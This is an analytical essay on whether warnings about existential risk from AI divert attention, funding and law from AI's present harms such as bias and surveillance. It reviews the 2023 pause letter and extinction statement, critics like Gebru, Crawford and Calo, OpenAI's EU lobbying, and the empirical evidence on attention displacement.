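# Does talk of existential risk from AI distract from its present harms?

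## What the distraction claim says and how it could be tested

The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) reduces the attention, money or law devoted to harms that AI systems already cause. Many researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies bias, fairness and accountability in these systems, have made this claim since 2023, when heads of AI companies joined academics in warning that AI might cause human extinction. Others answer that concern about one danger of AI tends to increase concern about the rest. Both are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can decide between them, provided the two sides specify what has shrunk and compared with what.

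### Terms

Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both critics and believers use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably, and proposed reserving "existential" for extinction.

This looseness makes it harder to count the relevant laws. A frontier-safety measure is a rule or program aimed at severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These risks include help with making weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control. A cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a month would be a disaster but not an existential one, so a count of frontier-safety measures overstates how much lawmakers have done about extinction specifically. It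 is still the natural count to compare with protections against present harms, because a government that took the warnings seriously would probably pass such measures.

Present harms are the damage AI systems already do: biased decisions, surveillance, exploited or displaced workers, deepfakes, and injuries for which nobody is held responsible. A present-harm provision is a rule or program aimed at these harms, such as a ban on discriminatory automated decisions. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division in different terms. A "high-risk system" is one used in a listed sensitive area such as hiring, credit or policing. A "general-purpose AI model" can be used for many tasks, and the most capable of these models carry extra duties for "systemic risk".

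People often call the two sets of worries "near-term" and "long-term", or "ethics" and "safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, objected to all four labels. Discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" doesn't fit it. AI that escapes control could do serious harm within a decade, so "long-term" probably doesn't fit that risk either. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it affects.

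### Four versions of the claim

Somebody who says that existential risk "distracts" may mean any of the following:

- the public worries less about present harms;
- officials spend less time on them;
- funders pay less for work on them;
- laws protect less against them.

Critics tend to combine different versions of the distraction claim. Bristow and colleagues summarize the complaint as saying that the extinction story distracts regulators, academics and funders, but it could distract one of these groups without distracting the others. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, drew similar distinctions for politics in general. He divided the public agenda into five stages: what interest groups promote, what the media cover, what audiences care about, what each policymaker prefers, and what policymakers settle on together, which he thought budgets measured best. He argued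 that each stage has room for fewer issues than the one before, so a concern can remain important to voters and still be dropped before anyone drafts a bill.

The versions also differ in whether more for one danger must mean less for another. A survey respondent can rate every danger 10 out of 10, but a committee's hours and a foundation's money are limited. Displacement is therefore easiest to avoid in the first version, and evidence that voters still worry about biased hiring software would not show whether officials do anything about it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, which found no consistent sign that reading about extinction lowered concern about present harms. The title is broader than that finding, because the outcomes it reported were people's ratings of what AI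 could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter, rather than officials' time, grants or laws.

### Motive and effect

Many critics also claim that AI developers talk about catastrophe in order to divert attention from the damage their products do. This claim about motive needs separate evidence, such as internal memos or records of what the companies lobbied for, because attention can be diverted without anyone intending it. For example, a scientist who sincerely fears extinction may take up half an hour that a minister would otherwise have spent hearing a union's complaint about software that fires people.

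A deliberate attempt to distract can also fail. Swoboda and colleagues thought the strategy was risky for a company, because frightened voters and policymakers would probably want more regulation now. Bristow and colleagues list whether companies gain at all from directing attention to extinction among the questions that divide researchers. A company might also gain from a diversion it never planned. So a memo that proved intent would leave the size of the effect unknown, and a measured loss of attention to present harms would not prove that anyone planned it.

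### Why attention might shrink or spread

Displacement occurs when one concern about AI receives less than it would have if the other had not been raised. Complementarity occurs when raising one concern increases what the other receives. Psychologists have a hypothesis for each. Under the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for anxiety, so a new fear pushes out an old one. Under the "affect generalization" hypothesis, worry about one risk spreads to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* discusses both hypotheses and describes the prior evidence as mixed.

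Zhu's own test also had mixed results, although he set out to defend a zero-sum theory, in which one issue gains public attention only as another loses it. He compared weekly news coverage with opinion polls in the United States from June 1990 to April 1991 for three issues: the federal deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. News about the deficit reduced concern about the war and vice versa, but news about either raised concern about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters often speculating about how the deficit or the war would affect the economy. He counted four of the six relationships between issues as competition, but two of those four were not statistically significant.

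Longer data series favor the view that issues compete for attention. Peng (2023) reported that in Americans' answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question from 1958 to 2020, issues mainly competed, and the balance between competition and cooperation did not change. The question's wording may explain some of this, since a person who names one problem as the most important passes over the others. Zhu had already responded to this objection, arguing that people who may name as many issues as they like still name only four or five on average.

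It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI, because wars and deficits are separate subjects, while extinction and biased hiring software are two worries about the same technology. A journalist or senator who starts on one may well go on to the other, as the reporters of 1990 went from the war to the economy. Research on environmental attitudes gives some support to people who expect complementarity. *Ascendant Public Opinion*, a study of American attitudes, estimates that concern about the environment is higher, and also more polarized by party, than it would be if climate change did not dominate the environmental agenda. But topics can compete for attention even when they share a subject. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, followed Twitter, blogs and online news for four months after the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014. They found that attention to the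 government and attention to the ferry's owner displaced each other, although both were part of the same story.

### Shares, totals and the missing comparison

An invented example shows why people can agree on the figures and still disagree about distraction. A parliamentary committee spends 40 hours on AI one year, 36 of them on present harms. The next year, after warnings of extinction, it spends 100 hours on AI, 60 of them on present harms. Suppose we also knew that a popular new chatbot had come out in the meantime, and that because of it the committee would have spent 80 hours on AI even without the warnings, 72 of them on present harms.

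| | Hours on AI | Hours on present harms | Share on present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the warnings | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Year after the warnings | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Same later year, had nobody warned | 80 | 72 | 90% |

A critic can point out that present harms fall from 90% of the committee's time to 60%, and a defender that the hours spent on them rise by 24. Both figures are correct, but neither measures displacement, which is the 12-hour difference in time spent on present harms between the second row and the third. Comparing those rows also shows that the warnings added 32 hours on catastrophe (40 instead of 8), of which 12 came from present harms and 20 from outside AI, perhaps from fisheries or road safety.

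With only the third row changed, the same two years could be a case of complementarity. If the committee would have spent 50 hours on AI without the warnings, 45 of them on present harms, then the warnings added 15 hours to present harms. The committee's diary contains the first two rows, but nobody can look up the third, because it is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the warnings.

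A similar question has come up in foreign aid, where money for AIDS may have displaced money for other health programs. The Center for Global Development, in *Is Donor Spending on AIDS a "Gross Misallocation of Resources"?* (2008), discussed an analysis by the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman of what donors had committed to health. AIDS took about 5% of the total in 1992–93 and about 30% in 2003–05, while the total grew from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion in 2004 dollars. On these rounded figures, everything other than AIDS fell from 95% of health aid to 70% but roughly tripled in dollars, though family planning shrank in real terms. The Center said nobody knew whether the other programs would have grown faster without AIDS, or slower without the attention the epidemic brought to health in poor countries. In *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?* (2011), Lordan, Tang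 and Carmignani wrote that nobody had yet fully analyzed the question, and they used a new dataset of health aid to do so.

A falling share of attention may not mean falling concern. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" had fallen by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. Yet on three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before, and on the fourth their ratings fell by only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, it can't separate the pandemic's effect from that of other events. School strikes and wildfires had also been in the news, and Evensen and colleagues acknowledged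 that these might have sustained concern that the pandemic would otherwise have lowered.

### Estimating what would have happened

Experiments are the cleanest way to estimate what would happen without warnings about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines about existential risk and showed a control group none, so the control group's answers approximate what people would say without the warnings. But the setting is artificial, since a few headlines in an online survey are much weaker exposure than months of news. Researchers also cannot randomly assign parliaments to hear or not hear about extinction.

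To study effects on officials, funders and laws, researchers have to rely on trends, which are hard to interpret because much else changed at the same time. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, shortly before the best-known warnings. Swoboda and colleagues argued that its success probably caused the surge in both AI investment and worry about extinction. It could have raised interest in present harms as well. If so, the rise in laws and grants for present harms after 2023 is poor evidence that the warnings did no damage, since the rise might have been steeper without them. Drafting records can sometimes provide better evidence. They could show displacement, and when it happened, if a sponsor says a clause on biased hiring was dropped to make room for one on frontier models. They could also show complementarity, as when a stalled privacy bill moves again because members have become frightened of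 rogue AI.

### Comparing provisions in the same policy

Several governments have adopted texts that contain both present-harm provisions and frontier-safety measures. Counting the paragraphs given to each is a bad way to compare them, because a paragraph may bind a company on pain of a fine or may merely deplore something. Five questions do better, put to each provision in turn:

1. Does it impose a duty, or only express concern?
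2. On whom does the duty fall: a developer, an employer who uses the system, a government agency?
3. From what date does it apply?
4. What is the penalty for ignoring it, and who can impose it?
5. Did it last, or did a later government or legislature delay, weaken or repeal it?

An invented statute might have ten sections on discrimination and one on frontier models. The ten sections only encourage employers to test their hiring software, while the single section requires developers to report serious incidents from next January and fines those that don't. By length, the statute is overwhelmingly about present harms, but its only enforceable duty concerns frontier models. In practice, it could still do more about present harms if the legislature postpones the reporting duty in December and a civil rights agency starts using the ten sections in its investigations.

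If a text contains both kinds of provision, even one working provision on present harms refutes complete displacement, the idea that fear of extinction leaves no room for anything else. It cannot refute partial displacement. The invented committee still spent 60 hours on present harms in the year when it lost 12, and a law with a modest rule on biased hiring may have started as a bill with a strict one. A text with no present-harm provisions doesn't prove displacement either, since industry lobbying may have killed them or the legislature may never have meant to pass any. Partial displacement is also the version worth arguing about. Swoboda and colleagues judged the distraction argument largely unsupported, but still accepted that talk of extinction could cause "some" distraction while doubting that it need be "significant". Whether it is significant depends on how much distraction there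 is, which a list of provisions can't show.

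## From early disputes to the extinction warnings of 2023

By 2016, years before ChatGPT, researchers were already arguing that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. The standard text on the danger of extinction was then a philosopher's book, and chief executives had not yet signed a statement about it.

### The dispute before 2023

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, developing an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good had made in the 1960s. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human minds far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell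 them how to control it. Bostrom worried that it wouldn't be, and in his best-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. Futurists had been writing bestsellers about such machines since the 1990s, but Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), a critical essay, credited Bostrom with making the subject respectable.

Over the same years, other researchers found faults in systems already in use. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-record searches. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated software that American judges used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants.

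Crawford and Calo (2016) cited both findings in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a *Nature* comment article with an early and clear version of the distraction claim. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, had just helped to organize four White House workshops on the technology. They complained that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate, especially the possibility of a machine that rules or destroys humanity. Meanwhile, there was no agreed method for assessing how deployed systems affected people over time. One program, meant to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications, recommended sending people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The program was trained on the hospital's records of people who had needed further care, and patients with asthma rarely appeared in them because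 the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care.

Crawford and Calo objected to other distractions besides extinction, including the trolley problem, in which a person must choose whether a runaway trolley kills five men or one. Commentators were applying it to driverless cars, and Crawford and Calo thought this left out larger questions, such as whether the money would be better spent on public transport. They wanted researchers to study how AI affects everyone it touches, and funders to pay for that work. They accused nobody of distracting people on purpose, but they did complain that companies could test AI on the public without sustained research into its effects, and often made changes only after a scandal.

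The dispute became more personal in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. Google fired her for refusing to withdraw it, according to Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*; Google maintained that she had resigned. The paper came out in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Some famous colleagues had stayed silent during this episode, and their silence became a grievance three years later.

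By then the distraction claim was common among academics who studied AI and society. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. Their paper, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, reported that stories of superintelligence and existential risk, "while important", may distract from pressing issues. One interviewee thought the vivid stories in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had made an AI takeover very easy to talk about, but that this didn't show it was the greatest risk.

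The study is weak evidence that anyone had been distracted. Chubb and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied experts' beliefs about the dominant stories rather than the stories themselves, and they did not measure the public's attention. The interviewees were also concerned about more than harm. They disagreed about how likely superintelligence was but agreed that the topic drew attention away from critical and diverse voices and from the opportunities of AI, including useful but little-noticed work in factories and on farms.

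### March to June 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter dated 22 March calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 2,000 people had signed by the end of the month, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the total later passed 30,000.

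The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is best remembered for its questions about "nonhuman minds" that might replace us and "loss of control of our civilization". But the signatories also asked for new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm caused by AI. They cited both Bostrom's book and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper to support their claim that AI poses profound risks.

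The letter's citation of that paper drew a critical reply from the researchers who wrote it, published by DAIR (2023) on 31 March. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered the discussion toward imaginary minds. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms: exploited workers and stolen data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called it dangerous "to distract ourselves" with a fantasized utopia or apocalypse. They wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and a say for the people most affected by AI, such as gig workers and immigrants facing automated border controls.

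The critics went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of AI's present harms. Its signatories had asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and had insisted that unelected tech leaders must not make such decisions. But the critics were right that the letter did not mention the workers who label data or the artists whose work companies had taken.

Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper who had also worked on AI ethics at Google, said the letter's priorities benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which carried her remark, noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

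The next big story, on 1 May, was Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Hinton, often called the "godfather of AI" for his work on neural networks, had spent a decade at the company. The next day, as Korn reported for CNN, he said he wanted to "blow the whistle" on systems that might get control over people. When CNN asked why he had not spoken up for Gebru in 2020, he answered that her concerns weren't as "existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than us and taking over.

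Critics saw Hinton's televised answer as an example of talk of existential risk distracting from present harms. Meredith Whittaker, who had organized Google employees against a military contract and was now president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company that AI's harms can be existential for the people who suffer them. She took Hinton's answer to mean that those harms were not existential to him. She also said she had seen no support from him when she and others were organizing inside Google. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

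Fortune (2023) reported on 3 May that the White House had called in the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to meet Vice President Kamala Harris, and that European lawmakers were speeding up their negotiations on AI rules. It also reported fears that hype about superhuman machines was distracting from safeguards for current products, most of which no law covered. On 15 May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton and the pause letter. They urged people to recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and pointed out that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for years.

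The day after their article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and he proposed that a new agency license the most capable models. He also told the senators that he worried about AI being used to manipulate voters.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. They included the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio also signed, as did two senior Microsoft executives and the vice president in charge of Google's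 center for responsible AI.

The 22-word statement does not mention present harms, so anyone who read only the statement would not have known that its organizers also called for addressing them. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organizers called it "crucial" to address the damage that people around the world were already feeling, and their director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks.

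Journalists and academics reacted at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published the next day, argued that if the industry leaders who signed the warning believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. This is a fair test of whether they thought the danger was imminent, but a weaker test of their sincerity. An executive who believes that the danger is some years off, or that rivals would carry on regardless, could keep building while sincerely asking governments to restrain everyone.

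In late June, *Nature*'s editors sided with the critics. They told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", arguing that such talk suits the technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms AI is causing now. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) quoted the editorial to rebut it, and found it especially troubling that such an influential scientific journal would dismiss the risk.

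### How the diversion was supposed to work

The critics gave several different accounts of how talk of extinction does damage, and one could be right while another is wrong.

Some critics were concerned with whom officials consult. If the great danger is a machine that nobody can control, the obvious people to ask are those who build the machines. Calo, writing in Undark in 2023, argued that pretending AI threatens our existence "only elevates the status of the people closest to AI". Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", pointed to a meeting with President Biden in the summer of 2023 at which AI executives made voluntary commitments. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they called these commitments "toothless". According to Bristow and colleagues, the critics also believe that people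 worried about extinction have been better at getting sympathizers into influential positions.

The meetings happened, but it is less clear that talk of extinction caused them. A government worried about AI for any reason would probably have called in the largest AI companies, and *Fortune* reported that the meeting with Harris was to cover near-term as well as long-term risks. It would be more telling to know whether officials met with fewer unions and civil rights groups than they otherwise would have.

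A second worry was that lawmakers would regulate hypothetical machines and neglect existing ones. Hanna and Bender wrote that research reports from corporate labs "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Deborah Raji, who audits AI systems for bias, said that the science-fiction story distracts from problems people could start working on today. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave examples of rules she thought the pause letter had pushed aside. Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go Wrong* reported that she wanted companies to disclose more about their training data and wanted legislation on where and when anyone may use large language models.

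Calo also argued that addressing extinction risk would cost companies far less than fixing present harms. Fixing bias, surveillance and lost jobs takes staff and money, which shareholders dislike, and he noted that the market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many of their privacy, security and ethics workers. For extinction risk, he expected vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to friendly computer science labs. The Center for AI Safety's statement fits this argument, since it committed its signatories to nothing in particular, but the pause letter doesn't, since a six-month halt would have interrupted the labs' main business. Later events could also refute his prediction, if governments imposed expensive duties on frontier developers to reduce extinction risk.

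Another argument was that alarm is good advertising. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, so warnings about it may make customers and investors afraid of missing out. "Doomsaying is great marketing," Calo wrote, and he thought it might also work on governments. American officials who believed in the danger might invest more and regulate less so that China didn't get there first. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors were more worried that language inflating what these systems can do lures users into trusting what they produce. If that is right, talk of extinction could increase present harms directly, for instance by encouraging a hospital to rely on a chatbot, even if it didn't change legislators' priorities. None of these writers offered evidence that frightening headlines had raised sales or trust, and fear could just as easily put customers off.

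Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted that the pause letter's concerns were valid in the long term, but said that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms, including security flaws. He predicted that the letter's exaggerations would lead companies to lock down their models even more, making those flaws harder to address. On this account, reduced access would make it harder for outsiders to find and fix present harms, even if officials cared about them as much as ever.

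The last worry was about who gets heard. Whittaker said that the people who had raised the earliest and most specific concerns were generally women, particularly Black women and other women of color, and that the world took notice only when it heard from "the father". Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislative attention. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", argued that when people talk about a machine as though it had a will of its own, responsibility seems to pass from the company that built it to the machine.

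Hinton's interview supports part of this, since he ranked Gebru's concerns below his own in front of a large audience. But his fame also brought her case back into the news. Journalists covering his resignation asked him about her and went to Mitchell and Whittaker for comment, so his warnings seem to have added to the attention these critics received rather than displaced it, at least in the press. Buolamwini, however, was talking about whether officials listened to these women more or less, which is a separate question.

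Calo also argued that money and attention are finite, as did an essay in the magazine *Noema* that July, and he took the word "priority" in the extinction statement as an admission of this. These limits could explain how most of the other diversions happen. His argument had changed less since 2016 than his view of the motives behind such warnings. He still thought that most signatories sincerely feared extinction, but he now suspected that market forces had also helped to produce the statement. The change is understandable, since many of the people now giving the warnings ran AI companies.

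### Developers on both sides

Some AI developers resisted the focus on extinction. In June 2023, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, said that spending all our time debating a takeover by superintelligent AI was "an absurd use of our time". That November, around the time of the British government's AI summit, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate challenges. The Center for AI Safety had pointed out in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

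Companies on both sides of this dispute had financial interests. OpenAI might have gained from a licensing system that smaller rivals could not afford. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and strict rules for powerful models would probably have made this harder. Cohere sold language models to businesses and had reason not to want customers frightened. Hugging Face, where Mitchell and Luccioni worked, depended on companies releasing models openly. So if a financial interest discredits Altman's warnings, it should also discredit Clegg's reassurance and, to some extent, the criticism from Hugging Face. I think such interests are a reason to check what people say, but they don't refute it.

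### OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act

The best documentary evidence on motive came from records that *Time* magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests and reported on in June 2023. They showed that OpenAI, lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2022, had repeatedly argued that the Act should not treat its general-purpose systems, including GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, as "high-risk". In a September 2022 paper, the company told officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses.

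The draft law set heavier duties for high-risk systems, including transparency and human oversight. In effect, OpenAI wanted those duties to fall on the employer or bank that used its model for hiring or lending, rather than automatically on OpenAI. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted earlier wording that would have treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave the makers of "foundation models", a similar category, a shorter list of duties. OpenAI said it had commented at the request of EU policymakers.

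The documents therefore show that OpenAI privately resisted protections against present harms months before its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called for regulation. They also fit Calo's suspicion that companies prefer rules about distant dangers to rules about current products. Altman gave more grounds for that suspicion in May 2023, when he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the rules became too burdensome, though he said a few days later that it had no plans to leave.

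The documents don't show that OpenAI used fear of extinction to influence officials. The lobbying took place in 2022, before the warnings of 2023, and the arguments that *Time* reported were about how customers used the models and what precautions OpenAI already took. Telling officials that AI might kill everyone would hardly have helped OpenAI persuade them to treat its products as ordinary tools. A wish to avoid costly duties would fully explain the lobbying. The documents also don't establish that OpenAI's arguments decided the outcome, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes.

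### A reply from inside the Center for AI Safety

Some of the people closest to the extinction statement accepted much of the criticism. In July 2023, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, philosophy fellows at the Center for AI Safety, wrote in The Boston Globe that people too often present future risks as though they "trump" present harms, and that rhetoric like Hinton's remark about Gebru "should be avoided". They accused AI companies of welcoming regulation in theory while resisting proposals that would interfere with their business, such as limits on training data to reduce bias. They conceded that without laws addressing both present and future harms, talk of large-scale risk might be little more than free advertising for those companies.

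But they rejected the idea that attending to future systems precludes attending to present ones. In their view, both dangers arise because corporations have an incentive to develop and deploy AI for their own benefit and that of their political stakeholders. A company racing to turn a research model into a consumer product will not make sure that it is either unbiased or safe. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* that August, Brauner and Chan similarly argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

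If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right about the cause, a law that changed the incentives, for instance by making developers pay for the damage their systems do, could reduce both dangers at once. The pause letter's signatories had also asked for liability, so on that point they were closer to their critics than either side's language suggested. Many other measures would help with only one of the dangers. A ban on police use of facial recognition, for example, would do little to stop a future system from escaping human control. Testing frontier models for their ability to help build weapons would not have helped Randal Quran Reid, whose photograph the *Globe* used to illustrate the article. He spent nearly a week in jail after a facial recognition system wrongly linked him to thefts in a state he had never visited.

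## Whether the argument holds: replies and counter-replies

Harding and Kirk-Giannini published their reply to the critics in a newspaper. Swoboda and colleagues, a group of seven researchers, most of them philosophers, published the most systematic academic reply in January 2025. They noted that critics had made the distraction claim in interviews, blog posts and editorials but hardly ever in scholarly work, so they wrote out the argument themselves before assessing it. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

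### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they urge self-regulation, it leads companies to frame public debate around the future, and it leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, the researchers asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

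| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; the money could help with both problems |
| Executives dominate policy and urge self-regulation | Partly: executives are prominent, but academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement | Unlikely; executives already had power and resources | Possibly, but companies commonly resist regulation anyway |
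| Companies frame debate around the future | Limited evidence; companies also respond to current scandals | Doubtful; whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping staff from warning regulators | Somewhat, if companies also play down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for the future | Apparently not; they have also acted on current harms | No; California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

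The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and Swoboda and colleagues doubted both. But their version is harder to defend than critics need, because it requires all four effects when one would be enough. If the extinction warnings had led politicians to neglect biased hiring software, critics wouldn't also need to show that investors had become overexcited.

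### Gaps in the reply

Swoboda and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence that talk of existential risk had contributed to AI hype and investment. This would count against the critics if somebody had looked for such evidence, for instance by asking investors what persuaded them, but Swoboda and colleagues cite nobody who had. Even if ChatGPT caused most of the growth in funding, the warnings could have caused some of it.

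Their case that companies don't steer debate toward the future is also weak. Their main example is from February 2024, when Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. A company that apologizes for an embarrassing product may still prefer to talk about the future when it meets legislators. The complaints about OpenAI's agreements with its staff don't rule this out either, because a company can silence its employees about current problems while its chief executive warns the public about superintelligence.

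The critics made the claim, so they bear most of the burden of supporting it, and "unsupported" is a reasonable verdict on a causal claim made without evidence. But Swoboda and colleagues also said that attention to current harms had not fallen, and that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulating AI now. These are empirical claims too, and they need the same kind of evidence.

Most of the evidence they offer comes from one web forum post written in late 2023. They cite it both for the idea that concern about extinction can amplify attention to other risks and for its data on policy, Google searches and the funding of AI ethics groups. The post's author considered each kind of data weak on its own, and was writing only months after the warnings. The rest of the evidence is a few policy examples, mainly President Biden's executive order on AI and the bills that California's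 governor signed or vetoed. These examples are evidence that concern about extinction hasn't completely displaced attention to present harms, but it could still have displaced some. Even the vetoed bill took up the legislature's time before it reached the governor.

Worry about extinction can also reach legislators without help from executives. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, makes this point. It describes a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2022 the program placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is good evidence that people worried about extinction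 have access to legislators, but not that this access draws attention away from AI's present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues did accept some trade-offs, and gave training data as an example. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice and abuse from their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI may think this would do nothing to prevent that loss. A developer with a fixed budget would have to choose which concern to spend it on.

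### Finite attention and copied focus

The four effects leave out the best case for displacement, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers made in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a *Noema* essay of July 2023. Since the people warning about extinction wanted action on present harms too, the researchers addressed why everything can't be a priority. They answered that governments pass only so many laws a year, that academics can't consider every risk at once, and that funders have to choose. They added that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so everyone ends up looking at the same thing.

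Limited attention explains why one topic displaces another, but copying matters more because it could explain why a small push has a large effect. If each member of a committee follows what the others are talking about, a few frightening speeches may shift its work much further than any member intended. Nobody has to plan this, and Richards and colleagues thought that most researchers raising the alarm were sincere and had simply not considered the side effects. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are poor evidence against this mechanism because their participants weren't among colleagues they could copy.

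Still, copying could also spread attention to present harms. Richards and colleagues conceded something similar, that discussion of rogue superintelligence at least draws the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety. They also expected the extinction warnings to take attention from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration, as well as from AI's present harms. But if more of that attention came from climate policy, less of it came from work on biased algorithms.

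Their boldest claim is that prioritizing existential risk may impair efforts against known harms, but "the converse is not true". Limited attention can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour a regulator spends on bias is also an hour not spent on extinction. The claim holds only if fixing today's problems also makes a distant catastrophe less likely, while preparing for the catastrophe does little for today's problems.

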